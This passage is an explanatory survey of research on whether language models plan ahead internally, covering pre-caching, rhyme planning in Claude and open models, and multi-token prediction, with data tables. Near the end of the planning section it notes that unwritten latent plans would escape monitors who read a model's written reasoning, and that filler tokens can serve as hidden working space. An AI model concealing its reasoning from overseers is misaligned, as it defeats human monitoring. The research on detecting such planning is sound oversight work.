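The random graphs in Saparov and colleagues' experiments may be a better model of ordinary text than either path-stars or balanced graphs. They contain many easy problems and very few hard ones, and the network trained on them learned only the easy ones. If text is similar, next-token training would teach short lookahead well and long lookahead poorly. This would be a version of the dilution argument in which the data contain too few examples that need long lookahead. None of these studies measured how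 much lookahead ordinary text requires. Saparov and colleagues also repeated their experiment in words, with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and larger problems were again harder to learn. The difficulty therefore isn't limited to lists of numbers, but the sentences still pose the same puzzle.

The evidence on memorised facts is also less clear in natural language. The question "What is the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo?" takes two lookups, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe the results on such questions as limited or mixed. Networks that find a ten-step path through 10,000 memorised nodes have thousands of clean examples of every link, whereas facts in text appear in many wordings and often in only one direction.

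Frydenlund expects the original problem to have little effect on large language models in general but sees more risk in symbolic training data, which developers increasingly use to teach reasoning. In such data, one token often determines the next. For example, a model trained on "1 2 3 4 5" can predict each number from the one before it without learning to count anything.

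## Do models trained on the next token prepare for later ones?

Models trained on the next token do prepare for later ones, but usually not very far ahead. Next-token training can teach a network to compute something that only later tokens need, and at least one commercial model has picked the rhyme for a line of verse before writing it. But in ordinary text, most of what helps with later tokens also helps with the next one, and the open models researchers have examined seldom plan more than a few words ahead.

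### How a later token trains an earlier position

A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, but it helps to imagine that each position has its own copy. Because of attention, the loss at position 50 depends partly on the copy at position 10. In a text of n tokens, the gradient for that copy is therefore a sum:

gradient at position 10 = effect on loss 10 + effect on loss 11 + … + effect on loss n

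The effect on loss 10 trains position 10 to predict the next token. The remaining terms train it to compute information that later positions can use, even if that information doesn't help predict the next token. In a text of 64 tokens, 64 terms connect a position to its own loss and 2,016 connect a position to a later loss.

The path-star shortcut removes this help from later tokens, because nodes that the network predicts by lookup send back almost no gradient.

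### Pre-caching or breadcrumbs?

A transformer's internal vector at one position often contains information about tokens several places later. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, offer two explanations. One is pre-caching, in which the network computes something because later positions will need it, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. The other is breadcrumbs, in which the network computes only what helps predict the next token, and later positions find the same information useful. For example, after "The detective", knowing that the subject is one person helps predict the next word and also helps choose between "his" and "their" a sentence later.

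To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues used what they call myopic training, in which the loss at one position cannot change the computation at earlier positions. Later positions can still learn to read the earlier vectors. If a myopic network predicts as well as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough, and any difference in loss measures the value of pre-caching.

They first built a task that requires preparation. At each position, the network receives a random number x and a signal that shows which of two answers to give. Usually the answer is x, but with probability p it is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. The sine of the current number is therefore useful only for later answers. A two-layer network that doesn't compute the sines in advance has to compute ten at once in its last layer, which is much harder than adding ten stored values.

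| p | Chance that no later position needs a given sine | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, blocked training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Dividing the losses by p makes the rows comparable. A network that always answers zero scores 1.26, so the blocked networks learned very little. The ordinary networks learned to store the sines even when 90% of them would never matter. Simple classifiers confirmed this. After the first layer, the vector at each position contained the sine of its own number and nothing about the sines of earlier numbers. After the second layer, it contained the earlier sines too.

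Real text gave a much smaller difference. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2's smallest design, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so these results are now mainly of historical interest:

| Training | Loss in nats |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Blocked gradients | 3.40 |
| Blocked, with earlier positions computed by the ordinary network | 3.26 |
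| No information from earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowered GPT-2's loss by 2.05 nats, and the blocked network kept 1.93 nats of that gain, or 94%. Breadcrumbs therefore explain most of what GPT-2 gained from context. The ordinary network also sacrificed little next-token performance to prepare for later tokens. A network that received the ordinary network's processing of the earlier text, and so could use all its own computation to predict the next token, had a loss only 0.02 nats lower. The blocked network did better than the ordinary one at the start of a text and fell behind as the text grew longer, as expected if it did not prepare for later tokens early on and so lacked stored results later.

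Wu and colleagues continued the training of the Pythia models, a family of open models, with and without blocking. The gap in loss between the two widened with model size, from 70 million parameters up to 2.8 billion, the largest they tried, and they conclude that larger models prepare for later tokens in a way that small ones can't. These runs began from models that had already finished ordinary training, so part of the gap may come from how badly a short period of blocked training disturbs an existing network. All the passages were 64 tokens long, so the experiments can't detect preparation for anything further away. Even in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the gradient from each position's own next token stayed larger throughout training than the gradient from all later tokens together.

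Preparing for later tokens mattered far more in multiplication than in prose. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks on products written with the last digit first and padded with zeros. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary network was right 99% of the time and the blocked network 26%. The padding gave the ordinary network useful working space. When the researchers padded five-digit numbers to ten digits instead of five, the ordinary network improved and reached 99% on the hardest products. The blocked network fell from 39% to 5%, because it was not trained to compute anything useful while reading zeros.

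### Three sources of the training signal

Even when gradients from later positions are blocked, a network can still learn to compute things before it needs them, because all positions share the same parameters. A computation learned because it helps at position 50 also runs at position 10, where it may not help predict the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) therefore divides the gradient for a given position into three parts. The direct part comes from the loss on that position's own next token. The pre-cached part comes from later losses that depend on what the position computed. The shared part comes through all the other positions and affects this one only because they share parameters.

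They then ask which part of the gradient produced a particular feature, meaning a direction in the network's internal vectors that a simple classifier can read. They train a network, find the feature's direction, and retrain the network from the same starting point on the same data in the same order. At every step of the second run, they calculate how far each part of the gradient moves the feature towards its final form.

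Experimenters tested the idea on two toy tasks. Each text began with ten random tokens. In one task, the remaining tokens repeated whichever token had been most common in the random part. In the other, they repeated whichever token had most often followed "A". Keeping count doesn't help a network predict the random tokens themselves, but two-layer networks kept count anyway. They did so less reliably when the experimenters blocked the pre-cached gradients or gave the two halves of the text separate parameters, and least reliably with both changes. No network with blocked gradients learned the task about "A". In that task, one layer must mark each token that follows an "A" so that a second can compare the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help predict the next token at the point where the network makes it, so only later losses can teach the network to make it.

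A network that plays the board game Othello is a more natural test. Rofin and colleagues trained one to predict legal moves from records of random games, where each token names the square on which a player placed a piece. Earlier researchers had found that such networks keep track of the board, and others had found that this internal board is unreliable. Rofin and colleagues suspected that the errors would concentrate on squares that don't matter for the next move. They counted a square as mattering if flipping its piece would change the set of legal moves. Classifiers did read those squares more accurately, at every layer. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each part of the gradient contributed to the internal board:

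| Part of the gradient | Squares that matter for the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The network learned about the irrelevant squares without any clear help from the direct part. Pre-caching contributed something, but the shared part contributed more, because a square that doesn't matter on this move often matters on another, and the network uses the same machinery both times. The analysis covers one training run and the 16 central squares, so the exact sizes of these contributions are less certain than the pattern. The pattern explains why a next-token predictor can have a real but uneven model of the world, since each part of the world gets more training when it affects the next token.

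Pre-caching seems to matter in some small language models too. Rofin and colleagues trained tiny four-layer networks on short children's stories. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.53, compared with 3.29 for blocked training, a gap six times as large as GPT-2's. Training lasted just 1,000 steps, so the gap may partly reflect slower learning in the blocked networks. These networks represented parts of speech and grammatical roles about as well as the ordinary ones did. However, a feature that tracked how far into the story a passage came did depend on pre-caching, which suggests that pre-caching matters more for a text's overall structure than for its grammar.

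Retraining a large model this way would take too much computation, so the researchers used an approximation for Gemma 2, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters. They disabled one feature at one position and divided the resulting change in later predictions by the change in the next prediction. A high ratio marks a feature that acts mainly on later tokens. Across about 14,600 features, those related to code, mathematics or the structure of text were more likely to have either a very high or a very low ratio. When the researchers strengthened features with high ratios, the model wrote more code and punctuation. This fits the results on multiplication, since code also depends on keeping exact track of details, such as which brackets are still open. The labels are rough, because one language model wrote the feature descriptions and another sorted them.

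Rofin and colleagues also trained simple linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead from Gemma's internal vectors. The maps relied less on features with high ratios than on those that acted on the next token. The researchers take this as strong evidence that a model's ability to look ahead comes from breadcrumbs and "not from implicit planning". Their conclusion is convincing for ordinary text, but the maps average over all kinds of text, so they would barely reflect a plan that a model makes only in unusual situations, such as at the start of a rhyming line.

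### Why decoding a future word doesn't prove planning

Researchers often look for plans with probes, simple classifiers like the ones that Jung and colleagues trained to predict story events from a model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but it doesn't show that the model planned anything. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, though the model only needs to add 2 each time. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

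Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning, which is planning that a model does without writing it down. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning, and must also cause it to write earlier words that prepare for that word, which they call backward planning. For example, a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the first condition holds. The second fails because the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was.

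Planning in this sense differs from pre-caching, and a model can do either without the other. Storing a sine for later is pre-caching, but it involves no goal. Choosing "an" because the next word will be "accountant" is planning, but the model uses the plan immediately and the loss on "an" rewards it directly, so no pre-caching is needed. Experiments that block gradients examine where a skill comes from in training, whereas experiments on latent planning test what a finished model does.

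*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimates how much information a network's computation before it writes a token contains about later tokens. For texts generated from a formal grammar, this information faded steadily with distance. Networks trained to find paths held a good deal of information about tokens further ahead, whether they had trained on the next token alone or on several at once. This suggests that next-token training can produce longer plans when the task demands them, but the estimate doesn't establish that the networks used the information.

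### Choosing the rhyme before the line

The best-known causal evidence comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, completed a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write word by word and find a rhyme at the end, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the experiment as an attempt to show that the model didn't plan.

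To trace the computation, they built a substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million features, many of which represent recognisable concepts. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The "rabbit" features later increased the probability of the final word. They also strengthened features that lead to comparisons, which helped produce the word "like" early in the line.

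The substitute only suggests what the real model might be doing, so the researchers tested the idea by changing the model itself:

- When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".
- When they suppressed both rhymes and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the model wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", although it no longer rhymed.
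- When they made the same change at any other token, it had no effect.

The model ended its line with the planted word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70% of cases across 25 randomly chosen poems. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", planting "green" led the model to write "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The whole line changed, including its grammar, so the model wasn't just replacing the last word.

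This meets both conditions for planning, and it shows that a language model can plan a line ahead. It is less clear how often it does so. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they can't tell whether their tools missed the rest or the model didn't plan. They also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successful cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further after pre-training, so the experiment can't show at which stage it learned to plan.

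### How far ahead do open models plan?

Hanna and Ameisen compared five sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 model, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks that require a short plan. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", the model has to choose the noun before it writes the article. English uses "a" much more often than "an", so a model that doesn't plan will usually write "a".

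The two smallest models always wrote "a", even where "an" was needed. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes wrote "an" correctly, but only the 14-billion model did so more than 80% of the time. Models below 14 billion parameters sometimes chose the wrong word even when they could work out the answer. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", they could still write "are 1 dog".

Inside the models, features for "accountant" were active before the article and strengthened other features that favour "an". Switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. Multiplying their activity by five greatly improved performance on sentences where the models had failed, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which seem to have the beginnings of the mechanism but use it unreliably. Amplifying random features by the same amount didn't help.

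Hanna and Ameisen tested two simpler explanations. The "accountant" features might favour the word "an" directly. But when they held all the model's other features fixed, the effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through the features that choose the article. Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. That is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the models planned in the same way.

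In couplets, by contrast, the 14-billion-parameter model seemed to start most second lines with little information about how they would end, though it found a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. Near the end of the line, features that detect the approaching line ending made the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound to match. Hanna and Ameisen then weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from both the original second line and the changed one, and steered the model toward the new rhyme again. It produced the new rhyme about equally often from either line, so the changed line was no better preparation for that rhyme than the original.

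The larger models did plan a few words ahead. A feature for "night" could become active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features while models continued children's stories, the larger models were more likely to write a whole phrase leading up to the word. However, only a minority of couplets involved such features.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen-3 models. They averaged a model's internal vectors over first lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added a multiple of the difference at a single token while the model wrote a couplet. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they pushed it toward rhymes in "-ight",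 it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether a line prepares for its ending, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. The remaining text no longer showed that the word had to rhyme, but all 23 models still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. A second experiment used questions whose answers needed either "a" or "an". In every model, pushing it toward a different noun at the question mark also changed the article.

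The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues require only that a line favour its rhyme more than chance would, while Hanna and Ameisen require a line written for a new rhyme to do better than the original, so a weak effect would pass the first test and fail the second. The test with the missing word also counts preparation that starts just before the end, since "bathed in a golden" is enough to suggest "light". In Gemma 2 9B, one of the models, Maar and colleagues traced much of the effect to two attention heads, parts of a layer that each draw information from earlier tokens separately. These heads carry the rhyme into the second line and usually affect the words only near its end, which is consistent with what Hanna and Ameisen saw in Qwen-3.

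Where a model stores the rhyme also matters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared probes with a causal test in 14 models from three families. Probes could read the coming rhyme from the line break, and the signal was clearest in the largest models. For the causal test, they ran a model on two versions of a first line, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". They copied the internal vectors at one token from the second run into the first, and counted how often the couplet then rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results for the two largest models in each family, with the vectors copied at every layer:

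| Model | Rhyme changed by copying at the last word | Rhyme changed by copying at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Copying the activations at the last word in every layer has nearly the same effect as changing the word in the prompt, so those figures mostly measure how well each model rhymes. Copying at the line break is more informative because the token there is the same in both versions of the prompt. Only Gemma-3 27B used the rhyme information stored there. Around its 30th layer, the rhyme stops depending on the last word and starts depending on the line break, and five attention heads account for about 90% of the effect. In the other models, a probe could decode the information at the line break, but it made almost no difference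 to what they wrote, so decoding it was not evidence that they used it to plan.

The same point weakens some of the evidence from Maar and colleagues. Their method worked in every model when they applied it to the last word of the first line, typically in the lower layers, where it may do little more than change the information about the word's sound that later layers receive. It had a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. Size alone doesn't explain this, because Llama-3 70B doesn't use the line break and the much smaller Gemma 2 9B does. Ma and Rui leave open what distinguishes the Gemma models. They also used only five pairs of prompts, and a model that keeps using information from the last word might still be planning in a way that their test can't detect.

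### Why next-token training produces so little planning

Some planning comes from pre-training alone. Maar and colleagues found it in base models, which have had no instruction tuning, although the instruction-tuned versions usually planned more. It is still unclear why planning remains so limited.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning takes up capacity, so a model learns it only after it has exhausted simpler ways to lower its loss. They also point to teacher forcing. A model that fails to plan for "accountant" has a higher loss on "an", but training then supplies the right article and the model can continue as if it had planned. Planning therefore lowers the loss on only one token per phrase. With rhymes, planning probably lowers the loss even less for most of the line. Almost any opening words can lead to "rabbit", so knowing the rhyme early does little to help predict them. The rhyme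 narrows the choice only in the last few words, where the open models begin to use it.

This account predicts that models will plan when a plan improves the prediction of a frequent token, and that they will learn each kind of plan separately. The evidence so far supports both predictions. The Qwen-3 models handled articles better than couplets and used different mechanisms for the two, and in Gemma 2 9B the heads that carried rhymes contributed little to choosing articles. The account also implies that evidence of planning in verse is of little use for judging whether a model can plan an argument or a proof.

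Hanna and Ameisen study these mechanisms partly because they matter for oversight. People who monitor a model for hidden goals often read its written reasoning, which wouldn't reveal a plan that the model never writes down. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in models of up to 14 billion parameters, but the ability grew with size, and they recommend monitoring it. Wu and colleagues suggest that blocked training might make models easier to inspect, because each computation would then serve only the next token. It stopped their network from using filler tokens as hidden working space for multiplication, but it also made the network much worse at the task.

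## What changes when a model is trained to predict several tokens at once?

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once. Models trained this way can solve planning puzzles that models trained only on the next token fail to solve, and they can generate text roughly two to three times as fast. On ordinary benchmarks the gains are smaller and less consistent, and the models usually predict the next token slightly worse. Under next-token training, an early position learns to prepare for later text only through gradients from later losses. Multi-token prediction also trains the early position directly to predict some of those later tokens.

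### The loss and two ways to build it

With n tokens, the loss at position t is

−ln P₁(xₜ₊₁) − ln P₂(xₜ₊₂) − … − ln Pₙ(xₜ₊ₙ)

where the model computes every probability from the text up to position t. P₁ is the ordinary next-token prediction, and developers can give the other terms less weight.

With n = 3, a model that has read "So long and thanks for" must give probabilities to "all", "the" and "fish" before it has read any of them. If these are 0.44, 0.40 and 0.35, the losses are 0.821, 0.916 and 1.050, or 2.787 in total. Next-token training would count only the 0.821 at this position. In the original example, "the" had a probability of 0.77 because the model had already read "all".

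Each extra prediction covers one position in the text and is not linked to the predictions for other positions. If a sentence could equally well continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", a perfect model gives "York" and "Angeles" a probability of one half each at the second position, but these probabilities don't show that "York" goes with "New". The model therefore still generates text with its next-token prediction, P₁, and the other predictions serve as an auxiliary objective.

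Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues at Meta made multi-token prediction popular with *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024). They put n heads on a shared stack of layers, and each head is one transformer layer that predicts one of the upcoming tokens. To keep the comparison with next-token models fair, they removed n − 1 layers from the shared stack. A model that generates with only its next-token head therefore uses n − 1 fewer layers than the next-token model it is compared with, which may explain some of its weaker results.

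The Chinese company DeepSeek instead chained the modules in DeepSeek-V3, a large model from December 2024. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) gives the equations. Each module after the first combines the previous module's vector with the true token just before its target, so the module that predicts "the" receives "all". This makes the predictions more accurate, but it also reintroduces teacher forcing, because a later module can use the revealed token.

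### How the extra loss teaches a backward search

On the path-star task, an extra target restores the supervision that the shortcut had removed. In the graph where the answer is 4, 8, 2, 7, a model at 4 has to predict both 8 and 2. It can't see 8 before predicting 2, so it has to start working back from the goal, as in teacherless training.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* tested this on graphs with two paths of five nodes. With 500,000 examples, networks that predicted just two tokens found the path every time, while next-token networks stayed at 50%. The paper then works out what such a network learns, using a simplified two-layer transformer and the smallest possible graph. One of its inputs is

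3–7, 6–0, 7–2, 3–6, goal 0, start 3

and the answer is 3, 6, 0. Only the 6 is hard. The network finds it in two steps:

1. In the first layer, each position copies the token one place before it. The last position, which holds the start, picks up the goal, 0. The 0 in the edge 6–0 picks up 6.
2. In the second layer, the last position searches the list for another 0. It finds the one in 6–0, which now carries a 6, and the network outputs 6.

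The network works backward from the goal. Both kinds of training could in principle produce this method, but gradient descent reaches it differently in each. The extra head, which has to predict the goal, reads directly from the first layer. The goal always sits one place before the last position, whereas any given place in the edge list holds it only one time in eight. The extra loss therefore rewards looking one place back from the start of training, whatever the second layer is doing. Once the first layer has learned this, the second only has to match identical tokens.

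Under next-token training, the first layer learns only through the second, which at the start spreads its attention evenly over all positions. The target is now 6, which never appears in the second-to-last position because the goal is there. The gradient therefore pushes the first layer's attention away from the position it needs to attend to.

The proof makes strong assumptions: the layers are trained one after the other, and the first layer's attention depends only on distance. The idealised network also gets the easy last step wrong. Given 3 and 6, it writes 6 again where it should write 0, and the gradient that would correct this is almost zero. So the theorem explains how the network learns the hard step but not how it completes the answer. Results from a standard eight-layer transformer, on graphs with five paths of five nodes, are consistent with this explanation. After three-token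 training, the transformer solved every test graph and attended mainly to the goal in its middle layers. After next-token training, it attended mainly to the start and scored 20%, which is chance level.

The paper also tried two harder puzzles. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, for instance 19 from 11, 14, 40 and 97, which works as (97 − 40) / (14 − 11). In the satisfiability puzzle, it assigns true or false to seven variables so that 45 conditions all hold. The networks generated their answers one token at a time in every case. The table gives the percentage they solved:

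| Tokens predicted in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| Satisfiability | 10.4 | 28.2 | 69.5 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 87.5 |

The satisfiability gain is very large, but it comes from a small network trained on only 50,000 examples. On Countdown, with a network 16 times the size and a million examples, next-token training did nearly as well as multi-token training. As with the paper's binary trees, some of the advantage therefore comes from the extra loss letting a model learn the same skill from fewer examples.

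### Results on code and ordinary text

Gloeckle and colleagues saw their clearest gains in programming. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of code and tested them on two sets of short problems, MBPP and HumanEval. These are the percentages the models solved at the first attempt:

| Tokens predicted in training | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 30.0 | 30.3 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 |
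| HumanEval | 22.8 | 22.2 | 24.0 | 20.6 | 20.0 |

Predicting four tokens at once worked best on code, and the gain grew with model size. The smallest models did worse than their next-token equivalents, while a 13-billion-parameter model solved 17% more MBPP problems than its equivalent. Multi-token training helped little on ordinary language. A four-token model scored slightly lower than the next-token baseline on multiple-choice tests, and a two-token model scored the same. On school mathematics, the two-token model beat the baseline after 200 billion training tokens but trailed it after 500 billion.

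Zuhri and colleagues repeated the comparison and found less benefit. Their four-token model with 7 billion parameters did worse than the next-token model on seven of nine standard benchmarks. After further training on mathematics, it scored 50.8% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, against 53.5% for the next-token model. After further training on code, it scored one point higher on MBPP and one point lower on HumanEval when each model had 16 attempts per problem. They followed Meta's design and removed three layers from the shared stack, so the deployed model was again shallower than the next-token model.

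When multi-token prediction improves results, planning is only one possible explanation. Gloeckle and colleagues speculate that the method helps because the loss gives more weight to difficult choices. Suppose a text runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, A, B, C and only the step from 5 to A is hard to predict. With three-token prediction, six loss terms depend on that step (A, B and C predicted from 5, A and B from 4, and A from 3), whereas an easy step accounts for three. With four-token prediction, the ratio is 10 to 4. This resembles the schemes that weight key tokens more heavily, but it doesn't need a second model to pick out those tokens.

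Their experiment on copying supports a simpler explanation. They trained small models on children's stories and tested whether the models could complete an invented two-token name that had already appeared. Models with up to 30 million parameters learned this much better with two-token prediction, but the advantage was gone at 100 million. It also disappeared for all but the two smallest models when they mixed in better training text. Next-token training teaches models to copy names anyway, so here the extra loss only helped models learn it earlier.

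When Gloeckle and colleagues discarded the extra heads of a four-token model and fine-tuned it on competition programming with the ordinary loss, it still beat the next-token model. The vectors in the shared layers must therefore have become more useful for code.

### A useful part and a noisy remainder

The extra loss also interferes with next-token prediction, and Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, traces much of the interference to one part of the gradient. In the example above, the model gave "the" a probability of 0.40 from two places away. The text does continue with "the", so the loss pushes the score for that word up in proportion to 1 − 0.40. One step later, having read "all", the same model gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The push splits exactly at that number:

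1 − 0.40 = (0.77 − 0.40) + (1 − 0.77)

or 0.60 = 0.37 + 0.23. The 0.37 pulls the early prediction toward what the model itself will predict once it has read more. The 0.23 is the remainder.

Suppose another text reads "thanks for all my". The push on "the" becomes 0 − 0.40, which is 0.37 − 0.77. The useful part is still 0.37, but the remainder changes from +0.23 to −0.77. If 0.77 is the true frequency of "the" at this point, the remainder averages to zero over many texts and adds only noise. If 0.77 is wrong, the remainder also contains the model's next-token error, which the ordinary loss already corrects.

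As a model grows, its next-token errors shrink while the randomness of text stays the same, so the remainder should get noisier. Teoh measured this in models from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, each with three extra DeepSeek-style modules. The remainder made up about 80% of the extra gradient that reached the shared layers. The useful part's signal-to-noise ratio was 4.1 times the remainder's in the smallest model and 4.6 times in the largest. Moving the network's internal vectors along the useful part lowered next-token loss, and moving them along the remainder raised it.

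Teoh's fix, Soft-MTP, cancels the remainder before it reaches the modules and the shared layers, using gradients that training computes anyway. It changes one line of code. The table shows how much each method raised the next-token loss on web text above that of an ordinary model, calculated from the published perplexities, and the average score on eight short multiple-choice and word-completion tests:

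| Parameters | Extra next-token loss in nats, standard | Extra next-token loss in nats, Soft-MTP | Score, next-token only | Score, standard | Score, Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 0.048 | 0.046 | 47.4 | 46.8 | 46.9 |
| 332 million | 0.040 | 0.036 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 50.5 |
| 689 million | 0.034 | 0.024 | 54.8 | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.030 | 0.016 | 56.8 | 56.8 | 57.3 |

Training a model to predict several tokens at once makes its next-token predictions less accurate, but the drop shrinks as models get larger. For comparison, 0.030 nats is about how much Hu and colleagues' model improved when its context grew from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. Teoh kept the shared layers at full size, so a lack of depth can't explain the drop. Soft-MTP roughly halves it in the largest model.

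To test whether the shared layers had improved, Teoh discarded the extra modules and fine-tuned the 1.2-billion-parameter models with the ordinary loss. On GSM8K, the next-token model scored 47.7, the standard multi-token model 48.6 and the Soft-MTP model 49.7. With 64 attempts at each HumanEval problem, the scores were 39.0, 40.9 and 43.9, in the same order. The models were trained for the same number of steps but did not use the same amount of computation. The extra modules cut training speed by about a fifth on Teoh's hardware, so an ordinary model could have trained on more text in the same time.

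Teoh's split suggests why the method helps much more with puzzles than with prose. On a path-star graph, each later node is certain once the model has read the one before it, so the remainder soon falls to almost nothing and nearly all of the extra gradient is useful. In prose, most words stay uncertain however much the model has read, so the noise persists.

### A horizon of a few tokens

In the programming experiments, the benefit peaked when models predicted four tokens at once, then declined. Gloeckle and colleagues also trained byte-level models, which did best when predicting eight bytes, or roughly three tokens at their conversion of about 2.7 bytes per token. Targets only three or four tokens ahead are too close to describe the structure of a whole function or chapter.

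Zuhri and colleagues think predicting the exact token at a distance is too hard to make a good auxiliary target. When they gave a tiny model 16 prediction heads, the heads that predicted further ahead had higher losses, which fell more slowly. Their alternative, token-order prediction, trains a second output layer to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. A token's score is the window size minus its distance, and a softmax turns the scores into target shares. If the next tokens are "all the fish" and the window is 4, the scores are 3, 2 and 1, and the target shares are 67%, 24% and 9%.

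On path-star graphs, where Frydenlund's similar ranking of future nodes had also worked well, this did better than predicting exact tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct paths after training on 300,000 examples:

| Paths × nodes per path | Next token | Two tokens, separate heads | Four tokens, separate heads | Four tokens, chained | Token order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 33.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
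| 5 × 3 | 19.5 | 19.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 × 5 | 32.5 | 59.0 | 100 | 33.6 | 100 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 100 |

The four-token networks may have done better with three paths because four tokens, unlike two, reach from the centre to the goal on a five-node path. The chained modules stayed at chance on both graphs with longer paths. This would be expected if the revealed tokens they receive bring back the shortcut, but the experiment doesn't test this.

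Token-order prediction trains a model mostly on the next few tokens, even when its window is much longer. A token's share of the target falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each place further ahead. Zuhri and colleagues set the window to the full length of the text, but tokens more than five places ahead make up less than 1% of the target when the upcoming tokens are all different. This is consistent with their tests, in which results showed no clear trend across windows from 4 to 4,096 tokens. At 7 billion parameters, the method beat next-token training on seven of nine benchmarks. The largest gain, from 24.3 to 30.9, was on TriviaQA, which tests trivia recall and requires no lookahead.

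### Right destination, wrong route

Training a model to predict later tokens can also distort what it learns about the next one. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* shows this with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. A tiny linear model trained only on single steps learned the four real links. When it also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a link from A to D that never occurs in the data. This happens because C and D both lead to E, so training the model to predict E from A sends gradient to both.

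The same thing happened in transformers that learned to navigate a random network of 100 points. Multi-token training made their internal vectors more alike for situations with the same future, which is part of what a good world model should do. But the total probability of legal moves fell from 0.995 with next-token training to 0.985 with four-token training, so moves along connections that don't exist became about three times as likely.

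On real taxi routes in Manhattan, the effects were small. Next-token models produced valid routes 99.3% of the time and eight-token models 99.5%. When the experimenters forced random detours, next-token models succeeded on 69.2% of routes and eight-token models on 71.6%, a difference hardly larger than the statistical error. The eight-token models were worse at telling apart situations that allow different moves. Adding a loss that ties each early prediction to the vector the model computes when it reaches that position reduced illegal moves and raised success after detours to 73.3%.

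### Speed, and who uses the method

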